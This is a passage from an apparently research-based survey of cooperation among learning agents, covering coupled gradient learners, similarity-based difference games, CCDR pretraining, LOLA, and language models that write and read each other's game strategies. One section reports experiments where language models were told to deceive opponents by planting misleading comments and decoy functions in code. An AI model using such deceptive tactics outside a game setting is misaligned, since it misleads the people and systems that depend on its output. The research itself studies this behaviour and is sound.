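It falls at a rate of 1 + *p*₂ as player 1 cooperates more, and rises at a rate of 4 − *p*₁ as player 2 does. Raising θ₁ does both. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small increase in θ₁ raises *p*₁ at the rate *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *p*₂ at the rate γ*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The chain rule gives

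∂*U*₁/∂θ₁ = −(1 + *p*₂)*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + γ(4 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

When both parameters are 0, both probabilities are 1/2 and the expression equals ¼(3.5γ − 1.5). This is positive when the coupling γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so selfish gradient ascent from the midpoint starts towards cooperation above that value and towards defection below it.

For any symmetric game with two actions, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for exploiting a cooperator and *S* for being exploited. The same steps give the threshold

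γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

provided the denominator is positive. With Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, it is 20/60, or 1/3. That is also the value ρ had to exceed before Hutter's naive learners would gain by cooperating. The two models disagree about simple gradient learners because Todorov and colleagues set the responsiveness by hand, whereas Hutter's learners started with almost none and had to acquire it.

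The threshold is exact only at the midpoint. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, the condition becomes γ > (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*), which rises from 1/4 near full defection to 2/3 near full cooperation. At γ = 0.5, two learners whose parameters stay equal would therefore move towards cooperation but stop once each cooperates two-thirds of the time.

Todorov and colleagues tested the formula on four games, using 100 values of the coupling γ between 0 and 1.5 and 20 random starts near the midpoint for each value. The coupling at which average cooperation first exceeded one half closely matched the calculated threshold in each game. The calculated thresholds were 0 for the Stag Hunt, 1/7 for a version of chicken, 3/7 for the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, and 5/7 for a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff is 6 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 for mutual defection.

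The direction of the first step doesn't determine where learning ends. On Hutter's version of chicken, the formula gives −0.2, so even uncoupled learners at the midpoint begin by swerving more. Hutter's naive learners also started near the midpoint, but they finished with one driver always going straight.

### Whether the cooperative end point is an equilibrium

Gradient learners can also settle at a point where a player would gain from a larger change. Todorov and colleagues check for this by holding one player at the cooperative limit, θ = 5, and trying 1,000 values of θ for the other. The next table shows what player 1 earns from the most extreme change, lowering its parameter from 5 to −5. Staying at 5 earns it about 3 in every row.

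| γ | Player 1 then cooperates | Player 2 then cooperates | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 4.96 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 82% | 3.94 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.31 |

At a coupling of γ = 0.7, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, although 0.7 is above every threshold calculated for this game. Todorov and colleagues found that the best deviation gains about 1. At γ = 1.5, the value in their main experiment, no deviation gains anything. All the trajectories they show at γ = 1.5 move toward the cooperative corner, while those at γ = 0 move toward defection.

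When coupling is strong (γ above 1), as in the last row, a player's behaviour depends more on the other player's parameter than on its own. Player 1 sets its parameter as low as it can and still cooperates 92% of the time, while player 2 stops cooperating. Each player in effect chooses the other's action, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player wants the other to cooperate.

For the same reason, mutual defection is not an equilibrium at γ = 1.5. If both parameters are −5, a player that raises its own to 5 earns 4.55 instead of 1, because the other player then cooperates 92% of the time and the first player only 8%. In a program game, mutual defection remains an equilibrium because principals can submit DefectBot, but in the sigmoid model a player cannot ignore the other's parameter. The result therefore applies to principals who have already accepted a rule that ties their agents together,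 and does not explain why they would accept it.

At γ = 1 the two probabilities are always equal, so player 1's payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², the same as against the opponent that copied a probability. Todorov and colleagues estimate each gradient by changing a parameter slightly and recomputing the true payoff, so their learners, unlike the policy-gradient learner in that example, account for the opponent's response and cooperate.

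### When the coupling has to be learned

In a final experiment, the players could also learn the semantics. Player *i* cooperates with probability σ(αθᵢ + βθ₋ᵢ + *h*), where θ₋ᵢ is the other player's parameter and *h* is the output of a small neural network with four hidden units. The network's only inputs are the squares and the product of the two parameters, so its slope at the midpoint is zero and the ratio β/α replaces γ there. If α is positive, gradient ascent initially moves towards cooperation exactly when β/α exceeds the same γ*.

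When α and β were fixed, the networks behaved like the sigmoid model with the same ratio. In the other runs, each player adjusted α and β as well as its network's weights to raise its own payoff. Players that started with α = 1 and β = 1.5, already above the threshold in all four games, reached the same high total payoffs as those with fixed coupling. Players that started with both at zero did not reliably learn to cooperate within 1,000 steps. In the conference abstract, Todorov and colleagues therefore limit the cooperative result to learners that are "appropriately initialized".

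Hutter's naive learners faced a similar obstacle. When a player becomes more responsive, the other player has a reason to cooperate later, but a simple gradient doesn't account for that benefit, so the player has to start out responsive. Todorov and colleagues did not try LOLA or SOS in their model, but Hutter's results suggest that the shaping term in these methods could supply the missing incentive. Each player also read only one number describing the other, and the semantics had largely fixed what that number meant, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network could learn to interpret another network's weights.

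## Agents that see only how similar they are

In a difference game, each principal submits a policy, as in a program game, but each policy sees only one number, which measures how far it differs from the other policy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse, Conitzer and Foerster, 2023) introduced these games. A difference function compares the two policies and gives each a number, usually with some random noise. Each policy then chooses its action in the base game, and this choice can depend on the number in any way. CliqueBot fits this description if the number is 0 for identical programs and 1 for all others.

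A principal's choice of policy affects how similar the agents appear to each other, so ordinary self-interest can be enough for cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues study that choice, which lets them avoid the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists.

Games that reveal only how similar the agents are aim to avoid three problems with achieving cooperation through full access to code. First, full access is rare in practice, whereas agents often know something about each other, such as that they come from the same code base. Second, full access allows a great many equilibria, including very bad ones. Third, most networks are too large to take each other's weights as input.

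That last obstacle may be getting smaller. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a midsize language model the weights of small networks (1,218 weights each) that play a repeated game. The model worked out the network's full decision rule in 62 of 66 replies, but repaired only 4 of 18 networks with an altered output. The model was far larger than the networks it read, so the result doesn't show that two networks of equal size could read each other.

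### A worked example

Suppose a player that cooperates gives the other player a gift of size *G*, here 3, and a player that defects keeps 1 for itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

Each principal submits a threshold θ, and its policy cooperates if its reading is at most θ. The reading is |θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*, where *Z* is noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each policy.

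If both principals submit a threshold of 1, no reading exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate. Now suppose the first principal lowers its threshold to 1 − *d*, which raises both readings by *d*. For *d* up to 1/2:

- The first policy cooperates if *d* + *Z* ≤ 1 − *d*, which has probability 1 − 2*d*.
- The second policy cooperates if *d* + *Z* ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − *d*.

The first principal gains 1 whenever its own policy defects, or 2*d* on average. It loses 3 whenever the other policy defects, or 3*d* on average. Its payoff therefore falls from 3 to 3 − *d*.

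| First principal's threshold | First policy cooperates | Second policy cooperates | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either. The first policy would still always cooperate, while the larger difference would make the second policy defect more often. So it is an equilibrium for both policies to use a threshold of 1.

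The first policy's cooperation falls twice as fast as the second's because lowering the threshold both raises the reading and makes the policy tolerate less. Cooperation therefore needs *G* to be at least 2. Cooperation also fails with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1, so lowering the threshold by a small amount *d* gains about 4*d* and loses about 3*d*.

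Any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both principals submit it. At 0.4, for example, each policy cooperates 40% of the time and each principal earns 1.8. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, since two policies with thresholds of 0 or below always defect.

### Noise and tampering

The amount of noise makes no difference in this example. If it ranged from 0 to 100,000, both principals could submit 100,000 and still cooperate fully.

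The shape of the noise does matter. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a reading can exceed any finite threshold, and full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. When *G* = 2 and the noise is normal with mean zero, both principals must submit the same threshold, which can't be above zero. Each policy then defects at least half the time, however small the noise is. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld called the effects of noise "kind of counterintuitive".

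Removing the noise makes cooperation more fragile in one respect. If both thresholds are 1 and one principal switches to 0.3, both policies observe a difference of 0.7, so the policy with the lower threshold defects while the other still cooperates. Without noise, only a threshold of exactly 0 supports full cooperation, and a policy with that threshold cooperates only with an exact match, as CliqueBot does.

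Tampering is a more serious problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider principals that can sometimes force a reading to 0. In the worked example, suppose the first principal can do this to the second policy's reading more than a third of the time. It then loses less than 2*d* by lowering its threshold by *d*, so it gains by defecting more.

### Which outcomes a similarity reading can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for difference games. For any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some difference function makes that outcome an equilibrium. Both principals submit policies that play their part in the outcome if the function returns 0 and punish the other player if it returns 1. The function returns 0 for this exact pair of policies and 1 if either principal submits anything else.

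The set of possible outcomes is thus as large as with full source code, but each outcome may need its own difference function, and some of these functions are very odd. For example, to support an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, the function returns 0 for two policies that behave differently and 1 for two copies of the first policy. Limiting the signal to one number doesn't exclude such functions, since the digits of a single real number could encode an entire program.

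A second theorem therefore restricts the difference function to something closer to real similarity. It covers threshold policies that can play any strategy on either side of the threshold, and it has four conditions:

- The base game treats both players alike, and each player's payoff is the sum of two separate amounts, one from each player's action.
- The difference function also treats both players alike.
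- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- High readings carry no information about how a policy will act. A principal can make its policy play any strategy while looking as different as possible from the other policy.

Under these conditions, both principals get the same payoff in any equilibrium where switching to another equilibrium can't help one without hurting the other. All such equilibria have the same payoffs. The main idea of the proof is that a principal with the lower payoff could submit a copy of the other's policy. Copies get the lowest readings, and equilibrium policies treat their opponents at least as well at low readings as at high ones.

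This makes it easier to choose among the equilibria, because the principals no longer disagree about which is best. In the worked example, a common threshold of *t* between 0 and 1 gives each principal a payoff of 1 + 2*t*, so both prefer *t* = 1. With full access to source code, one principal could insist on an outcome that gives it 3.5 and the other 1.5. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that principals will reach the best equilibrium. If one submits a threshold of 1 and the other submits 0.5, the first gets only 0.5, which is less than it would get from mutual defection.

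The conditions exclude many games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, where the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators must then play a game of chicken. A natural difference function can get both players to cooperate, but in the best equilibria one earns 3 and the other 1. Hutter's learners had a similar difficulty, since predicting each other helped them trust but did not settle who should give way.

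Unequal signals can also produce unequal payoffs. Suppose one policy sometimes gets a false high reading when it faces a copy of itself, and defects as a result. Its principal then earns more than the other principal, even though its policy has worse information.

### Similar in what respect

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that cooperating only with people very like oneself is hardly an ideal. Oesterheld replied that the signal has to measure how cooperatively the two players approach the game at hand. Sharing a hair colour is irrelevant, and two programs that share 99% of their code may differ in the 1% that decides whether to cooperate. Conversely, two policies that would punish defectors in different ways could still count as similar, and cooperate, if the difference function looks only at how each policy treats similar opponents.

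The signal must also depend on the policy. In models of tag-based cooperation, agents see each other's labels, but an agent with any policy can carry any label. A defector can therefore copy a cooperator's label, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two principals, both agents always defect in every equilibrium. Simulated populations sometimes sustain a little cooperation anyway, because a label whose carriers happen to cooperate spreads until defectors adopt it, and by then another cooperative label may have appeared.

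### A Prisoner's Dilemma that networks must learn to play

To test whether neural networks could learn to cooperate on the basis of similarity, Oesterheld and colleagues needed a game that gave them no other reason to cooperate. Most complex versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are repeated games, and repetition provides another reason. The simple one-shot game avoids this problem, but cooperating in it takes no skill.

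The High-Dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma is a one-shot game in which each player's action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection. A player loses more the further its own function is from the defecting one, and loses five times as much for the same distance between the other player's function and the cooperative one. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −6.

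Each policy is a network with about 9,000 parameters that takes the difference reading as its eleventh input. The difference function compares the two networks' outputs on 50 test cases and averages the distances between them. Each test case includes an invented reading between 0 and 0.2, because using the real reading would be circular, since it depends on the outputs being compared. The game then adds noise between 0 and 0.1 to the average.

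The networks take turns training, with one staying fixed while the other adjusts its weights to raise its own payoff. The gradient includes the effect of those adjustments on the difference reading, which in turn affects the other network's action. Oesterheld told AXRP that without this part of the gradient the networks learn to defect, as a standard policy-gradient learner does against an opponent that copies its probability of cooperating.

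### Cooperate with copies, defect against random networks

Even with the right gradient, networks that started with random weights failed to cooperate. In each of 26 runs, at least one network finished below −5, and the average payoff was −5.257. The average was probably lower than the payoff for mutual defection because the networks had not learned to defect perfectly.

Oesterheld explained that large random networks tend to look alike, so the networks were not too different at the start. But a random opponent does not reward similarity, so the best reply is to defect. A network that defects gains nothing by learning the complicated cooperative function or using the similarity reading.

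The solution is a short pretraining stage called CCDR, for "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". Each network learns to maximise the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. When it plays its copy, the gradient goes through both players, so the network learns the action that is best if both take it. The stage takes 100 training steps, or about 30 seconds on a laptop. The resulting networks cooperate at low readings and move gradually towards defection as the reading rises.

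Oesterheld and colleagues then trained pairs of these networks against each other by the same turn-taking method. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two networks usually earned almost the same, with an average gap of 0.04, which is consistent with the second theorem.

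The amount of cooperation varied widely. The lowest payoff in the 26 successful runs was −4.854, barely better than mutual defection. To check that the final pairs were in equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In 25 of the successful runs, no change improved a network's payoff, and in the other run only three did. Before the turn-taking stage, almost half of such changes had improved the payoff. The test can't rule out that a larger change would improve a network's payoff.

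### Why the networks unlearn some of their cooperation

Pairs cooperated almost fully right after pretraining, then lost part of that cooperation quite quickly. Oesterheld gave AXRP two likely reasons. The first is that a pretrained network often cooperates about equally at every reading from 0 to 0.1, so its opponent can defect a little more, raising the reading within that range, and still get almost as much cooperation.

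A simplified model shows how steeply cooperation must fall. Let a policy cooperate with probability 1 − *x*/*a* at reading *x*, reaching zero at *x* = *a*. The noise runs from 0 to ε, and the difference function averages the gap between two policies over readings from 0 to *K*, where *K* is larger than ε. Two copies of this policy are in equilibrium only if

1 + *aK*/ε ≤ *G*

If *K* is ten times ε and *G* = 5, cooperation has to reach zero by a reading of 0.4. The ratio *K*/ε matters because a principal can change its policy only at the readings it will receive. If those are a tenth of the readings that the difference function covers, the measured difference is only a tenth of the change. A steeper curve makes up for this by reducing cooperation sharply even when the measured difference is small.

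Oesterheld's second reason is that lost cooperation is hard to recover. If a network cooperates with its exact copies only 60% of the time, an opponent can't raise that to 100% by becoming more similar. Each small loss therefore tends to last, whether it comes from imperfect training or a chance to exploit a flat curve. Oesterheld also recalled that networks lost some cooperation even when paired with exact copies, so differences between the networks can't be the only cause. It remains unclear why the pairs stop at partial cooperation instead of continuing to full defection.

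### Opponent shaping without pretraining

Oesterheld and colleagues tested LOLA, which takes account of the opponent's next learning step, on randomly initialised networks. They tried 128 combinations of settings with five runs each, and counted a run as a success if both networks earned more than they would from mutual defection.

Six combinations succeeded in at least three of the five runs, so the researchers ran each another 20 times. The best succeeded in 12 of the 20, but in seven of those 12 the networks did not stay above the mutual-defection payoff throughout the last 5,000 of the 30,000 steps. Payoffs often jumped sharply from one step to the next, so whether a run counted as a success could depend on when it stopped.

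In a stricter test, cooperation also had to survive a later stage of turn-taking. Only two combinations passed in at least three of five runs. In 20 further runs of each, they succeeded 13 and 12 times, with average payoffs of about −4.3 in the successful runs. CCDR was more reliable and more cooperative. However, LOLA sometimes found conditional cooperation from a random start, which turn-taking alone almost never did.

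### What the pretraining leaves unsolved

CCDR prepares a network for copies and random networks, but the network will meet opponents that have trained to win. Some of these may be conditional cooperators and others skilled defectors, and learning to recognise random behaviour doesn't teach a network to tell them apart. In many other games, the best reply to a random opponent does badly against a competent one. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that further progress will need training methods that deal with incentives more directly, as opponent shaping does.

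Both networks in each pair also received the same pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that two principals who adopt this method can reach a partly cooperative equilibrium, but not that principals would independently choose the method.

The experiment also assumes that someone will compute the difference reading and report it honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could do this, or that agents might notice that similar training procedures had produced them. Kundu and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper leaves open how to measure similarity in practice, and they study that question for language models.

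### Later approaches to similarity

Later researchers have mostly used similarity without training networks to respond to a difference reading. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses it to change the rewards. Each agent has a string of artificial genes and receives its own payoff plus the other agent's, weighted by the fraction of genes they share. If two agents share three genes out of four and play the game from the worked example, cooperating is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 to the cooperator and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

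Rewarding agents for their relatives' success removes the dilemma, whereas a difference game leaves the players' interests unchanged. The distinction is clearest when only one player has a choice. An agent rewarded for its relatives' success would give up 1 so that a close relative gets 3, even if the relative could do nothing in return. In a difference game, a self-interested principal's agent would not do this in any equilibrium.

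Evolution can produce a similar preference without a designer setting the rewards. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents controlled by neural networks evolved to feed their own offspring. They could recognise their direct offspring but no other relatives, and recognition mattered less than the tendency of relatives to stay near each other. The paper suggests measuring relatedness by the distance between networks' parameters, which would give a graded signal like the one in a difference game. But networks with different parameters can behave identically, so the distance between their outputs is a better guide to whether they will cooperate.

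Other researchers want agents to judge similarity for themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. If such an agent has learned that another agent tends to act as it does, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. Difference games avoid this kind of reasoning, which is called evidential. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current AI systems, consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. These agents had to infer from behaviour how similar their partners were.

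## Language models that write and read each other's strategies

Most of the networks described so far couldn't interpret another network's weights, so researchers gave them something simpler, such as a predicted move or a measure of similarity. Language models can read and write programs, so they can play something close to Tennenholtz's original game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner were the first to study language models in this setting.

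### Predicting cooperation from code

The first test, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), measures whether models understand strategic code. It contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the Python library Axelrod. A model reads a program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program gives the correct answer. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices.

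Many of the strategies are well known, so a model might recognise a name without working out what the code does. To rule this out, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made two harder versions of the test. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless class names. The obfuscated version also uses random strings as function and variable names, but the logic of the code stays the same.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
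|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names made little difference to the best models, so they were mostly following the programs' logic. Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on each version, but it dates from 2025, and current models are much better at programming.

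A high score on SPARC is not enough to decide whether to cooperate with a program. CooperateBot and tit-for-tat both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, so the correct SPARC answer is "yes" for both. A self-interested reader also needs to know how the program responds to defection, because the reader can safely exploit CooperateBot but not tit-for-tat. In the terms used earlier, SPARC covers *q* but not *r*.

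### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, submitted programs ten times. For each submission, each copy wrote a plan in words and then turned it into a Python function. The two functions then played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game used to test LOLA.

Before writing a new program, each model sees the program its opponent used in the previous match and the full history of results. During the match, each program also receives the opponent's current code and can analyse it.

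Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three goals and ran each pairing ten times. Agents with the payoff goal had to maximise their own score. Those with the cooperative goal had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Those with the deceptive goal were invited to mislead the opponent where this helped, and reminded that the opponent would see their code.

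Agents of every type generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. The payoff and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Deception brought little benefit, since deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. The payoff agents were strongest in the Coin Game, but the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the opponent.

GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures, which defend against something the opponent's program did, and they did most of the direct imitation. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code designed to mislead. Payoff agents mixed exploitation with defence.

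The feint figures probably measure intent to deceive more than successful deception. GPT-4o read each agent's written plan, which the opponent never saw, and the deceptive agents had instructions to describe any deception in their plans.

In one deceptive program from the Coin Game, the code differs considerably from the agent's plan. The agent had worked out that its opponent followed a fixed rule for chasing coins, so it planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide this with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, but the finished program contains neither. Anyone reading it can see a loop that tries each move and scores the opponent's likely reply. The program also appears to mix up the two coins, so it predicts that the opponent will chase the wrong one.

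### Which goals survive

To find out which goals would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population containing all three types. If *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *R*ᵢ its average payoff against the current population and *R* the population's overall average, the share changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *R*)

Types that earn more than average spread. In the Coin Game, the payoff type took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

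Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these end points as approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose because agents in the simulation can switch only among three goals, not to any program. The simulation also tracks goals instead of moves, so the agents in a stable deceptive population don't necessarily all defect.

### Inspection or repetition

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that programs' use of their opponents' code during a match was highest at the first submission and then fell sharply. A likely reason is that a model writing its first program has not yet seen anything by its opponent, so only the program can read the opponent's code, during the match. Later, the model has already read the opponent's last program and can build its response into the new one. GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of later programs as independent of what the opponent had submitted before.

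Reading the program an opponent used in the previous match is closer to watching past play than to program equilibrium. CliqueBot and FairBot read the program they are about to face, so a principal that switches to a defecting program loses their cooperation immediately. An agent that has read only the previous program discovers the switch after the match and can't punish it until the next one.

The experiment can't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner never ran it with the code hidden. Repeated play could account for much of the cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of moves. Reading code could still have helped at the end of a match, where tit-for-tat can't punish a defection, but few programs seem to have relied on it by then.

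Models also write cooperative programs when they can't see each other's code. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for 1,000-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simulated population of 12 agents, successful attitudes then spread until one took over. From equal starting numbers, the aggressive attitude won at most 27% of runs for any model and prompt style, less than the 33% expected by chance. The cooperative or neutral attitude won the rest, and the neutral strategies also cooperated with most non-aggressive opponents.

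That advantage largely disappeared under harsher conditions. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were random errors, the aggressive attitude won between 52% and 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar used different models and much longer matches than Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, so comparing the two experiments doesn't directly measure the effect of reading code.

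Measuring the effect of access to code directly would require the same models to play the same game with and without it. *CoopEval* (2026) has a suitable design, since it tests six models on four social dilemmas under several mechanisms for supporting cooperation, including repetition and binding contracts. None of these mechanisms lets a player read the other's strategy, though Glass suggests adding one that does.

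A smaller experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner comes closer to CliqueBot. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, using tools such as keyword searches. Over ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs could therefore cooperate despite differences in wording that would have made CliqueBot defect. But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat when the analysis was inconclusive, so the programs might have cooperated as often without comparing any code.

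### Rewriting a program to suit its partner

In Lin and colleagues' training method, language models read each other's code between matches. They chose code because a network's weights are hard to interpret. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A single layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and a network that took the weights as input would have to learn that all the resulting lists are equivalent.

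Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, improves one agent's program at a time while the other stays fixed.

1. A language model, here o4-mini, reads the fixed program and writes one for the other agent.
2. The computer runs the new program. If it crashes, the model receives the error message.
3. The two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of the states, moves and rewards.
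4. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to revise the model's prompt, and the model tries again.
5. After a set number of attempts, the agents swap roles. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

Lin and colleagues tested it on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game is the best example of the difficulty.

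| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. But against a partner that chooses at random, A averages −6.3 and C averages 3.7, so learners that explore by trial and error easily learn to avoid A. The language model could read what the other program would do, and the pair reached the best outcome immediately. It also quickly found the best outcome in the other two games.

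Both final programs for the Climbing Game choose A every time without reading anything. One contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." Comments don't affect how a program runs, so this one could only influence the language model that writes the other program.

Once both programs always choose A, neither player gains by changing, whether or not it can see the other's code. This outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the base game, although Lin and colleagues say that their method seeks program equilibria. The experiments also don't test trust, because players who share every payoff have no reason to exploit each other. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, programs like these would end up defecting, since defecting is the best reply to any program that ignores its opponent.

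The method was less reliable in Level-Based Foraging, where agents move around a grid collecting food. Lin and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid and required the two agents to pick up each item together. Some games came close to the best known score, about 0.55, but the average fluctuated widely and fell towards the end, and some programs crashed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable. The method returned the programs from the 16th step, which had the highest average.

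### Strategies written in prose

Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, published in August 2026, uses neither code nor repetition. The dictator has 60 units of money to share or take, and the language model that decides sees only the two written strategies. Nobody sees past decisions, so a strategy can treat recipients differently only based on what they have written.

A player with *v* units of money gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient 0. When two strategies meet, each is the dictator once. If both share, each earns 6.87 in total, and if both take, each earns 4.11. If only one takes, it earns 7.55 and the other earns 3.43. The two decisions together therefore form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

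Glass entered nine strategies, totaling about 500 words, and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient, including each strategy against itself. The table gives every decision, since each strategy shares with every recipient it does not take from.

| Strategy | Rule | Takes from | Number that share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | Selfish | 8 | 59.1 |
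| Cooperation coalition | Share only with those who cooperate conditionally | All except itself, Mirror and Conditional cooperator | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat Generous | Selfish, Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with other conditional cooperators | Selfish, Generous | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
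| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend on whom it meets in a non-trivial way | Selfish, Generous | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | Nobody | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everybody | 1 | 40.4 |

### Why conditional cooperators lead

Sharing costs a dictator 0.68, while receiving a share is worth 3.43, about five times as much. A strategy's score in this tournament is therefore

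37.0 − 0.68 × (shares given) + 3.43 × (shares received)

Selfish keeps all nine of its shares but receives only one, from Generous. Generous gives nine shares and receives five, because Selfish and three conditional strategies take its share without giving one back. Mirror gives eight and receives eight. It finishes just 0.05 ahead of Cooperation coalition, which saves 3.38 by giving five fewer shares than Mirror but loses 3.43 because Chivalry refuses to share with it.

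Glass also compares the strategies opponent by opponent. For six of the nine, including Generous and Selfish but none of the top three, some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Glass points out that such comparisons hold only for this set of entrants, because someone could always write a strategy that recognises and punishes a particular rival. A population of only Selfish is still an equilibrium, as two DefectBots are. A newcomer that takes from Selfish earns exactly what Selfish does.

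Cooperation also costs unusually little under these payoffs, because a dictator who shares loses less than the recipient gains. If every unit of money were equally valuable, the loss would equal the gain, and two players who always shared would do no better than two who always took. Glass varied the value of sharing and found that cooperation took over soon after mutual sharing became worth more than mutual taking. Below that point, the population turned mostly to Selfish.

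### Punishing or protecting the generous

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry treat unconditional generosity differently. If there are no selfish strategies around, Generous earns as much as a conditional cooperator and can spread unnoticed. Selfish newcomers would then have many Generous players to exploit.

Cooperation coalition deals with this by taking from Generous, which discourages people from being so easy to exploit. Chivalry instead takes from anyone who would take from Generous. A dictator saves only 0.68 by taking from Generous, and loses 3.43 whenever Chivalry refuses to share in return. Taking from Generous therefore leaves a dictator better off only if there are more than five Generous players for every Chivalry player.

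Two conditional cooperators can fail to cooperate even when they have read each other correctly. Both strategies here would share with cooperators and punish Selfish, but each treats the other's policy as an offence, so they take from each other. Each earns 2.76 less from their meeting than it would if they shared.

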